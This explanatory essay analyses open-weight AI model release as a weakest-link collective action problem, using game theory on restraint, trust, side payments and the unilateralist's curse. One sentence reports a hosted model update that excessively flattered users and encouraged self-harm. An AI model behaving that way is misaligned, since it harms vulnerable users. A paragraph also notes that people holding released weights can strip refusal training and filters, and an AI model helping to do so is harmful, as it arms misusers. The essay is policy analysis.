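# Open-weight AI release as a weakest-link collective action problem

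## Open weights, public goods and how individual choices add up

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. These releases help researchers and small firms, but they also reach people who want to do harm. One common argument is that safety from that harm is a collective action problem, because each developer decides for itself how careful to be, everyone lives with the combined result, and that result may depend mostly on the least careful developer.

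People who accept this view draw different conclusions from it. Some think restraint achieves little unless nearly every developer joins in or somebody enforces it. Others think one more release hardly matters once a comparable model is out. A third group thinks a single developer's restraint still gives others useful time. All three conclusions depend on a few facts about model weights and a little economics.

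### What a weight release hands over

Training a model means adjusting its billions of weights until its outputs are good enough. For leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who downloads them gets the product of the training without paying for it, which is much of the reason open-weight models appeal to universities, start-ups and countries without a large AI industry.

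Access to a model comes in degrees. A developer can keep it in-house, let customers use it through an app, or let them send it requests from their own software through a programming interface (an API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on their own examples. In all these cases the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control. The important step for misuse is letting the public download the weights, and a developer that does so is a releaser. Many people loosely call such models "open source", although most releasers keep back their training code and data. The weights alone are enough to run the model and change it.

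*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what a developer can still do before releasing a model's weights: update the safety filters, cut off a user, watch for suspicious patterns of use, or shut the model down. After release, the developer can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machine.

Two OpenAI models from 2025 illustrate the difference. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosted. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not reverse this release. It could publish a better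 version, but it had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

A developer who regrets releasing a model's weights still has some recourse. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which deters many casual users, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists halting downloads as one way to slow a model's spread. But motivated people will still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

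A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which helped to write that framework, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first. Z.AI then widened access through an API and released the weights last, after safety evaluations. Restraint here includes such delays and limits as well as a refusal to publish.

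Safeguards are hard to preserve once a model's weights are released. The filters that check requests and answers on a hosted service are separate from the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests lasts longer, but people who have the weights can remove that too, sometimes by accident while adapting the model for a harmless purpose. Misusers do not each need the skill to do this, because, as Tse and colleagues note, one capable team can strip the safeguards and post the altered model for everyone else.

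Removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, is a more durable precaution. In research by the UK AI Security Institute with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this was over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. The protection is incomplete, because a user can still supply the missing information to the model. But it means that developers who publish their weights can differ a good deal in how careful they have been.

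### Safety from misuse as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's enjoyment of it takes nothing away from anyone else's, and if excluding people from it would be impossible or far too expensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* includes the standard examples of street lighting, lighthouses, national defence and clean air. The word "public" refers to these features, and it matters little whether a government or a private firm supplies the good.

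Safety from the misuse of open-weight models fits this definition well. If nobody has published a model that would help to start an epidemic, everyone is safer, including people who have never heard of open weights and developers that did nothing to bring this about. National borders make little difference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing the risks of these models as an area of mutual interest, partly because the models spread across borders and no single developer can control them.

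A downloadable model is close to being a public good, since any number of people can use copies of it. A release may therefore supply one public good while reducing another, protection from misuse. For many models the benefits surely outweigh the harm, but the weakest-link argument covers only misuse and can't settle whether a release is worthwhile overall.

Public goods encourage free-riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. A developer that withholds a model gives up users, revenue and some standing among researchers, while the added safety benefits everyone, including its competitors. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety in general because companies bear the full cost of their safety measures but cannot capture the full benefit.

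Some public goods require people to contribute something, as taxpayers do for street lighting. Others require people to refrain from doing something, such as polluting. Restraint in releasing open weights belongs mainly to the second kind. The economist Vilfredo Pareto described the temptation in such cases in 1916. If everyone else holds back, a person who doesn't gains a lot, and the community loses very little.

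The last part of Pareto's description holds for smoke, because one chimney among thousands adds very little. It may not hold for model releases, depending on how the separate contributions combine.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that other rules apply in many practical cases. Let *g*ᵢ stand for the contribution of person *i*, and *G* for the amount of the good that everyone ends up with. An aggregation rule is the formula that leads from the individual contributions to the total:

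- Sum: *G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ
- Weakest link: *G* = min(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ)
- Best shot: *G* = max(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ)

Hirshleifer illustrates the weakest-link rule with a low-lying island called Anarchia, an example Brooks retells and criticises in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along a stretch of the coast. The whole island floods once the sea tops the lowest dyke, so that dyke sets everyone's level of protection, and anything the neighbours build above its height is wasted. Ordinary free-riding fails because a resident who builds nothing and relies on the others gets flooded along with them.

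*System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city wall to illustrate all three rules, though Varian had computer systems in mind, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. If the city's safety depends on the wall's overall strength, the builders' efforts add up. If the wall is uneven and safety depends on its lowest point, only the minimum effort counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, only the maximum effort counts. Varian adds that many systems combine these rules.

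AI safety looks like such a mixture, and Blomquist and colleagues match its parts to different rules. Shared standards for testing models need contributions from many parties. A breakthrough in making models robust has to happen only once, and then everyone can use it. But unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone, much as a disease that breaks out in one country can spread to the rest. The argument about open weights concerns this last part.

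Suppose five developers each have a caution score, where 0 means publishing a highly capable model with no precautions and 1 means publishing nothing that anyone could misuse. The scale is hypothetical and serves only to show how the rules behave. Four of the developers score 0.9 and the fifth scores 0.1. The group's average is 0.74, which looks fairly careful. Under the best-shot rule, which takes the highest score, the group gets 0.9. Under the weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest, it gets 0.1, the same as if all five had scored 0.1.

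The differences between the rules become plainer when one developer changes its behaviour:

| Caution of the five developers | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| One careful developer rises to 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| One careful developer drops to 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The careless developer rises to 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

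Under the minimum rule, only the last of these changes affects the outcome. A careful developer makes no difference by becoming more careful or, more uncomfortably, by giving up. Before using game theory to study how developers would react to one another in this position, we need a reason to think the minimum is the right rule for open weights.

### Why the least careful release decides

The reason is that misusers can choose which model to use. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will look for the one that suits the purpose best, and the care taken with the other four does not prevent that.

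The same point can be made in terms of hazard. Let each developer's hazard be one minus its caution, *h*ᵢ = 1 − *g*ᵢ. The four careful developers then have a hazard of 0.1 each, and the careless one has 0.9. A misuser who can choose freely among them will choose the largest hazard, max(*h*ᵢ) = 0.9. Everyone else's safety is therefore set by the least cautious developer, 1 − max(*h*ᵢ) = min(*g*ᵢ) = 0.1.

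*The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses a similar pairing, in which the defending group's result depends on its lowest individual effort (weakest link) and the attacking group's on its highest (best shot). The best shot in that contest is the highest effort among several attackers, whereas here it is the best tool available to one attacker. In both settings, adding strength at the strong points does not help the defenders.

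The rule matters in practice only if releasers differ in caution, and from the outside they appear to. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it adversarially fine-tuned versions of them and reported that these did not reach its threshold for high capability. DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with open-weight models of similar capability and presented no comparable evaluations, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. This does not establish that they were less cautious, because both companies may have judged their models safe, and without a common standard outsiders have to rely on the companies' own judgment.

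However, a careless developer matters only if its model is capable enough to be of real help. A hobbyist who publishes a feeble model with no safeguards would score close to 0 for caution but endanger nobody. The simplest way to include this is to multiply capability by lack of caution, so that hazard becomes *h*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ(1 − *g*ᵢ), where capability *k*ᵢ also runs from 0 to 1. If all five models have a capability of 1, nothing changes. If the careless developer's model has a capability of 0.5, its hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.45. At a capability of 0.1, its hazard is 0.09, slightly less than the 0.1 of each careful developer, so the careless developer no longer sets the level.

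So the weakest link is the least cautious developer among those whose models are good enough to matter. Tse and colleagues set a similar boundary for their framework, which covers open-weight models whose capabilities in risky areas approach or match the best available. They think simpler evaluations and self-governance are enough for releases well below that level. A developer far enough behind to be harmless this year may not be next year, so the measured lag between open and closed models matters a lot in the debate.

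Which release is most dangerous also depends on who misuses it. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. In the hands of someone with one ordinary computer, the most dangerous release may be a smaller model from a different developer.

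Brooks has a more basic objection to the island story, which also applies here. A nervous resident of Anarchia can build a dyke around their own plot. On a square island split between two people, that means walling three side-lengths instead of two. This costs 50% more for a dyke of the same height, but it protects the plot whatever the neighbour does.

Some protections against the misuse of AI do not depend on releasers, such as better-defended computer networks and DNA suppliers that screen the sequences people order. Open weights can help by giving defenders models that they can adapt and run themselves. If these defences were good enough, the least cautious release would matter much less. So far they are uneven and largely untested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so for now a good deal depends on what developers release.

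Suppose one of the four careful developers has a new model ready and must decide whether to hold it back, while a fifth developer seems likely to publish something comparable. By holding back, the careful developer would lose users and income. If the minimum rule holds exactly and the fifth developer goes ahead, that changes nothing. But holding back may make a large difference if the fifth developer's model turns out weaker or arrives a year later, or if somebody can persuade or compel that developer to wait.

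## A model of release when the least cautious developer decides

What a careful developer should do depends on what its rivals do, and their choices depend on what they expect from it. Game theory is the study of such decisions, and a very simple game is enough to work out when self-interested developers can sustain restraint, how much trust this requires, and what happens when one of them is unwilling to hold back.

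### The release game

Suppose *N* developers each have a model capable enough to substantially help misusers. Each decides whether to withhold or release its weights without knowing the others' decisions. If all *N* withhold, developer *i* gains a benefit *B*ᵢ from the resulting safety. If even one releases, misusers have what they need and no developer gets the benefit, which is the weakest-link rule in its strictest form. By withholding, developer *i* also gives up the private gain *c*ᵢ from releasing, whatever the others do.

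If we count the payoff from releasing as zero, developer *i* can end up with one of three results:

- Everyone withholds: *B*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ
- Developer *i* withholds but somebody else releases: −*c*ᵢ
- Developer *i* releases: 0

*B*ᵢ includes only what the developer gains or cares about, such as a lower risk of lawsuits, public backlash, or harm to people its staff want to protect. It leaves out the wider benefit to the public.

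*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes the sources of *c*ᵢ, the gain from openness. A developer that opens a model gives up licence and subscription income, but it earns a better reputation and leaves users to pay for running the model. In this analysis, developers generally prefer to keep a model closed if it performs well from the start, because they can charge for it. So *c*ᵢ may be small or even negative for a leading developer, and that developer will withhold its model for commercial reasons alone. Developers somewhat behind the leaders probably gain the most from releasing, because they would find it harder to sell access.

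Developer *i*'s best choice depends on what the others do. If somebody else releases, developer *i* loses *c*ᵢ by withholding and achieves nothing, so it should release too. If everyone else withholds, its own choice determines whether a release happens, and it should withhold if *B*ᵢ is greater than *c*ᵢ.

If *B*ᵢ exceeds *c*ᵢ for every developer, this is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if sure that all the others will. It has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. Either all withhold or all release. A mixture is not stable, because any developer still withholding after a rival's release could save *c*ᵢ by releasing too. Every developer prefers the outcome in which all withhold, but making the models more dangerous does not make the all-release outcome unstable.

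Brooks reproduces the smallest version of this game from a textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer. There are two players, the benefit is 2 and the cost is 1. Put in terms of model releases, with the row developer's payoff first, it looks like this:

| | Other withholds | Other releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Withhold** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Release** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

According to the textbook, it is sensible for both players to choose the cooperative option (here, withholding), since both then get 1. However, a developer that withholds risks losing 1, while one that releases risks nothing. In a third equilibrium, each developer withholds with a probability of 0.5. This equilibrium is unstable. If each developer thinks the other is slightly more likely than that to withhold, both should withhold, and if slightly less likely, both should release.

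### When a developer would rather release

Now suppose that *B*ᵢ is smaller than *c*ᵢ for just one developer. That developer will release even if it is certain that everyone else is holding back. Once the others know this, they will release too, because they would lose something by holding back and protect nobody. This happens even if they had a great deal to gain from everyone holding back.

If *B*ᵢ is smaller than *c*ᵢ for every developer, the payoffs used so far produce a game that game theorists call Deadlock. Joint restraint would leave every developer with *B*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ, which is less than zero, so the developers are better off if they all release. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating although all would gain from cooperating. The public may still suffer badly if all the developers release.

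A prisoner's dilemma also requires that releasing be worth more to a lone releaser than to one of many. That seems realistic, because a lone releaser gets all the users and attention. Suppose each developer gets 2 if all withhold and 1 if all release, while a lone releaser gets 3 and a developer that withholds while others release gets 0. Whatever the others do, each developer then does better by releasing, so they all end up with 1 instead of the 2 they would have had if all had withheld.

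Developers in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that binds all of them, but in a Deadlock they would lobby against it, so pressure for the rule would have to come from somebody else.

Which of the two games developers are in can depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race to develop AI in which players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Two safe players get 1 each per round and two unsafe players get 2 each, so a single round is a Deadlock. But unsafe players also build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. With these numbers, mutual caution is better for the players themselves once the risk passes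 about 13%.

### How sure a developer needs to be

In the assurance game everyone is willing to withhold, and the only obstacle is doubt about the others. We can work out how much doubt it takes. Suppose each rival withholds with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The chance that all *N* − 1 rivals withhold is then *q*ᴺ⁻¹. A developer that withholds always pays *c* and gets *B* only if all the others hold back too, so it can expect *q*ᴺ⁻¹*B* − *c*. Releasing gives it 0. Withholding therefore pays when

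*q*ᴺ⁻¹ ≥ *c*/*B*

The table gives the smallest *q* that satisfies this condition:

| Number of developers | *c*/*B* = 0.1 | *c*/*B* = 0.5 | *c*/*B* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

When the benefit is twice the cost, a developer with two rivals needs to be 71% sure that each will withhold. With nine rivals it needs to be 93% sure of each, and with 19 rivals 96%. A group of mostly reliable developers can still fall short. If each of nine rivals is 90% likely to withhold, the chance that all nine do so is only 39%.

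Doubts also reinforce one another, because rivals make the same calculation. A developer that would gladly withhold its model may release it because it suspects that a rival does not trust it to withhold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that rivals decide independently. If they all respond to the same thing, such as a law or a test result they all accept, they will tend to withhold or release together. In the extreme case where they always make the same choice, the chance that all of them withhold is just *q*. A developer with *c*/*B* = 0.5 then needs to be only 50% sure that they will withhold, however many rivals it has.

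Developers could also reduce the need for trust by making binding conditional promises. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) considers players who commit to a rule for responding to the others' choices. In weakest-link games, matching the lowest contribution stands out as a rule. A developer following it would withhold its model only as long as every other developer did, so it would not be left as the only one withholding. The rule is fairly easy to follow here because a developer can always release a withheld model later. However, it would not stop a developer that prefers to release whatever the others do.

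If developers can choose how careful to be, there may be many stable outcomes. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, show that a weakest-link game of this kind has a range of equilibria. Each player has a preferred level, the amount it would choose if everyone else were sure to match it. Any common level from zero up to the lowest of these preferred levels is stable. All the players would prefer the top of the range, but at any lower level, nobody gains by moving up alone.

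Jack Hirshleifer expected players to settle at the top of the range of equilibria. Cornes and Hartley give a theoretical reason to doubt this. They study a weaker-link rule, under which contributions above the minimum still count for something. That game has only one equilibrium, and they track it as the rule approaches the strict minimum. In one of their examples, each player has an income of 1 and gives equal weight to private spending and the public good. The top of the range is then a contribution of 0.5 each, but the single equilibrium approaches 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of players. This is 0.33 for two players and 0.09 for ten.

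This is a mathematical way of picking one equilibrium out of many, and treating it as a forecast of how AI companies behave would be a stretch. Still, the result is consistent with the table above, where larger groups have a harder time coordinating. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, also conclude from laboratory tests that people do not automatically solve such coordination problems.

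### Developers with different stakes

Real developers differ in what they would gain from joint restraint. Suppose there are five, each of which would give up 1 by withholding:

| Developer | *B*ᵢ | *c*ᵢ | Net gain if all withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fifth | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |

The first four developers could keep an agreement to withhold if they were the only capable ones. The fifth is 0.2 better off releasing than withholding, so it breaks the agreement and the others follow. The first four then lose a combined net gain of 6.5.

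The other four developers could pay the fifth to withhold. A payment of just over 0.2, made only if it withholds, turns its net loss into a small gain. All five then prefer joint restraint, and the first developer could easily make the whole payment by itself.

In practice, the payment would have to be larger, because just over 0.2 is enough only if the fifth developer is almost certain that the other four will withhold. If it thinks each of them is 95% likely to withhold, the chance that all four do is 81%, and its expected benefit falls from 0.8 to about 0.65. It would then want a payment of at least 0.35. The other developers need confidence too. The fourth, for instance, must be about 90% sure that each rival will withhold before it does so itself.

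Side payments are also limited by what the other developers gain from the agreement. If the fifth developer stood to gain 8 by releasing, it would need at least 7.2 in compensation not to release. That is more than the other four together gain from the agreement, so they would do better to let it release.

A further difficulty is that nobody else can observe *B*ᵢ directly. Once developers know that reluctant ones get paid, the fourth developer has a reason to claim that its benefit is 0.8 when it is 1.5. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, mention such misrepresentation as a problem whenever the parties differ, but do not analyze it. The payments would have to continue for as long as the weights were worth withholding, while a single release would end the arrangement permanently. A sixth capable developer might also appear and ask for the same terms.

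Instead of paying the fifth developer, the others could make restraint cheaper for it, perhaps by helping it earn money from hosted access. Lowering its *c*ᵢ from 1 to 0.7 has the same effect as paying it 0.3. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) finds that everybody benefits when even one player's likely costs fall, but it also gives examples in which sharing better technology achieves nothing.

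If developers can be more or less cautious, payments may be useful even when none of them is about to defect. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, considers two people who want different amounts of a weakest-link good. Left to themselves, they get at most the lower of the two amounts. The efficient amount generally lies between the two, but moving towards it makes the less willing person worse off. A developer that worries more about misuse might therefore pay a less worried one to take more care.

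### Free-riding, and where it comes back

Free-riding brings no net gain under the weakest-link rule, as in the example of the island of Anarchia. To see how much difference the rule makes, suppose five developers would each get a benefit of 4 from complete restraint and lose 1 by withholding.

Under the sum rule, every withheld model adds a fifth of the total benefit, or 0.8 for each developer. Each developer loses more than that by withholding, so they all release. They end up with 0, though each would have received 3 if all had withheld. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even if a lone releaser gains no special advantage.

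Under the weakest-link rule, the same developer knows its release would eliminate the entire benefit. If the others are withholding, it gets a benefit of 4 from withholding and a loss of 1, so it withholds too.

Free-riding returns whenever one party can do a job on everyone's behalf, such as paying the fifth developer. Each of the other four gains at least 0.5 from the agreement, so any one of them would be willing to pay a little over 0.2 if nobody else did. But each has a reason to wait for another to pay. The same problem arises with checking whether developers are secretly preparing a release, punishing one that breaks the agreement, or building defences that protect everyone from misuse.

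Verifying a treaty and enforcing it depend on countries' efforts in different ways. Arce and Sandler treat verification as a "better-shot" good, for which the largest effort counts most, though smaller ones still help. One excellent inspector may be nearly enough, and each country would prefer that another employ it. They treat enforcement, for example against smuggling, as a "weaker-link" good, because smuggled goods will flow through the country with the laxest controls. An agreement on model weights could therefore have too few volunteers to watch for violations and, separately, a country where nobody acts on them.

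Cornes and Hartley give an example of how transfers can help when only the largest contribution counts. Two players have an income of 8 each. In equilibrium, one contributes 4 and the other nothing, and their payoffs are 16 and 32, so each would prefer to be the one who contributes nothing. Now suppose the player who expects to contribute gives 4 of its income to the other. The recipient, with an income of 12, contributes 6, and the payoffs rise to 24 for the giver and 36 for the recipient. Both are better off, and it is clear who should contribute. By analogy, developers that want an agreement monitored might do better to fund one capable body than to wait for each other to act, although the example leaves out the politics of choosing that body.

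### Leaders, institutions and private information

If trust is the main obstacle, someone has to align the developers' expectations. Arce and Sandler analyse how leaders and international institutions can do this by sending signals. In the plain assurance game, a simple announcement can be enough. If a respected body says that everyone should withhold a certain kind of model, and each developer knows that the others have heard and believe it, none has a reason to do otherwise. Events can have a similar effect. Arce and Sandler cite the 1985 announcement of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which helped governments agree on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

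Signals can also help in harder cases. In one of Arce and Sandler's weaker-link games, each player contributes 0, 1 or 2 units. Without an institution, the only stable outcomes have one player contributing 1 unit and the other none. The free-rider gets 3 and the contributor gets 1. An institution could instead choose at random among three plans, in which both players contribute 2 units, the first contributes 2 and the second 1, or the first contributes 1 and the second 2. It tells each player only how much that player should contribute. Neither player gains by disobeying, and each gets 3.67 on average.

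The scheme needs no penalties, but a player who is told to contribute 2 units can expect the same payoff from contributing 1 or none. Any small extra incentive to contribute less would break it, so it would be an unreliable basis for an agreement about weights that nobody can recall after release.

In Arce and Sandler's model, players know one another's payoffs, but AI developers do not know how badly a rival needs the users or publicity that a release would bring. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, an early draft of their work on the subject, Barbieri and Malueg (2011) study weakest-link games in which each player knows its own cost but only the distribution of the others' costs.

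A little extra effort is useful in such a game only if every other player makes it too. Let *v*′(*g*) be the value of a little more of the public good at level *g*, and *H*(*c*) the chance that all the other players have lower costs than *c*, and so contribute at least as much. In the best equilibrium, wherever contributions fall steadily as costs rise, a player with cost *c* contributes up to the point where

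*v*′(*g*) × *H*(*c*) = *c*

The same confidence threshold applies to each extra bit of caution. The player multiplies its benefit by the chance that every other player will be at least as cautious.

The discount can be severe. Take a case in which the value of the good is *G* − *G*²/2 and most players have low costs, with an average of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The costs follow the distribution *F*(*c*) = *c*^(1/4).) Barbieri and Malueg's formula then gives an expected level of 1 minus 0.2 for each player:

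| Players | Expected level with private costs | Expected level if all costs are known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

With five players, provision falls to zero even in the best equilibrium, because no player can rule out that one of the other four has a high cost. The players are no greedier than they would be if everyone's costs were known.

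Talking can solve this problem if the players can be specific enough. Barbieri and Malueg find that when each player can state its exact cost, telling the truth is an equilibrium and gives the same result as if everyone had known the costs from the start. When players can report only whether their situation is favourable, they no longer report honestly. If this carries over to AI, a general pledge to be responsible would do little to reassure rivals, but detailed disclosure of what a developer plans to release, and what it would lose by waiting, might reassure them much more.

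### Mistakes by well-meaning developers

All the trouble so far has come from self-interest or from fear of other people's self-interest. But a harmful release can happen without either. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any one of whom can take some step on behalf of all. Each goes ahead if it judges the step to be beneficial. If the step is in fact harmful and each person has a probability *p* of misjudging it, independently of the others, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

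*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose a model is too dangerous to release and each developer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With one developer, the chance of a release is 5%. With five it is 23%, with ten it is 40% and with 20 it is 64%. The chance rises because more developers could make the mistake, even though each is as careful as before.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. A group's average judgment may be accurate, but its most optimistic member decides what happens, and that member's judgment tends to be more optimistic in larger groups. In one of their examples, the true value of acting is −1 and each person's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single person wrongly decides to act about 16%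 of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

The curse also makes self-interested restraint harder. If nine rivals each have a 5% chance of releasing by mistake, the chance that all nine hold back is only 63%. A developer whose *c*/*B* is above 0.63 should release, even if it believes every rival means well.

One remedy is for each developer to demand stronger evidence before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how strong the evidence should be if the action's true value is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the true values and the errors in estimating them have the same standard deviation. Someone acting alone should go ahead if their estimate is above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, above 1 standard deviation. They also suggest sharing evidence, deferring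 to existing laws and customs, or holding a majority vote.

A vote cannot restrain a developer who is willing to ignore the result. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives an earlier version of the argument, in which five countries could each cool the planet alone. Four agree to be bound by a vote. The fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas doubt that the fifth country should have a vote, but excluding it would not stop it from acting.

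The formula assumes that developers err independently. If they all rely on the same evaluations, their mistakes will tend to coincide, and the chance of at least one wrong release will be closer to 5% than to 40%. The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people often take the curse to apply to any group of agents, when rational ones would allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues' higher thresholds are one way to do so. But this works only if a developer knows roughly how many others face the same choice and those others are equally careful.

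A more fundamental objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this case and notes that Bostrom and colleagues partly concede it. Many scientific advances came from people, such as Galileo, whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have deferred so much to authority that a bias towards acting alone was a useful corrective.

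The objection seems strong for most open-weight releases. When a release is beneficial, it is good that many developers can make it, because a few overcautious ones will not prevent it. The curse is a worry only if the release does more harm than good, and it is most serious if nobody can undo the mistake. Those conditions fit a small number of very capable models much better than open weights in general.

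### What the simple game leaves out

The release game has a single round, while real developers can wait, watch one another and change their minds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the further the leading firm gets ahead of it, the greater the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, racing is one equilibrium and slowing down to let safety catch up is another, much as in the assurance game.

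In Fudenberg and Koh's game, racing is no longer an equilibrium if the risk is high, because a firm that has got ahead would do better to stop until its rival or safety research caught up. In the one-round game, by contrast, mutual release is stable however great the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's game is about the speed of development, though, so unlike a firm that has published weights, a firm that pauses can reverse its decision at any time. Fudenberg and Koh also find that slowing down together is harder if firms can temporarily hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

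The release game also treats all models as perfect substitutes, so one release gives every misuser the full capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) instead models groups that find alternatives to a withheld model at different speeds. A well-funded attacker might steal a comparable model or use a foreign one, while small organisations that want to defend themselves have to go without. In the main example, which uses illustrative numbers, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43 years, so withholding delays the defenders more. Casual misusers, however, often have no good alternative, so a release gives them almost the full benefit of the model.

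This means that *B*ᵢ need not be positive. If a release would help defenders more than attackers, joint restraint would make everyone less safe, and a developer that released anyway would benefit the others. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to release with hardly any restrictions, across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards comes out best in 44% of them and controlled access in 18%. Controlled access rises to 32% when Commey allows a wider range of assumptions, so these percentages depend on the assumptions chosen and should not be read as the probability that a policy is best.

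A developer can also choose an option between withholding a model and releasing it, which is to give it to defenders first and to everyone else later. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this option. In its model of cybersecurity, immediate release strengthens attackers and defenders at once, a complete embargo strengthens neither, and early access gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. The paper cites Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before that model's public release. The release game does not include this option, because it counts every delayed release as either restraint or defection.

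Finally, the game leaves out the order of release. Suppose joint restraint is worth 2 to each developer, the first to release gains 3, and anyone who follows gains nothing. Each developer then gains more from releasing first than from joint restraint, so an agreement to hold back would be hard to keep. But once one developer has released, the others have no particular reason to follow, and some may keep selling access to their closed models.

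## The view that only near-universal restraint or outside enforcement works

In the simplest version of the release game, a developer that withholds its model while a rival publishes one loses users and protects nobody. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reasoned similarly in February 2026 when it dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its explanation is probably the clearest case any leading developer has made that restraint works only if nearly everyone joins in or somebody enforces it.

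### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Since 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Early versions described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Under those versions, Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) abandoned this approach because of what the company calls a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on many developers. If one paused to work on safety while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research, so its pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough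 to prepare for. The passage is almost unchanged in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

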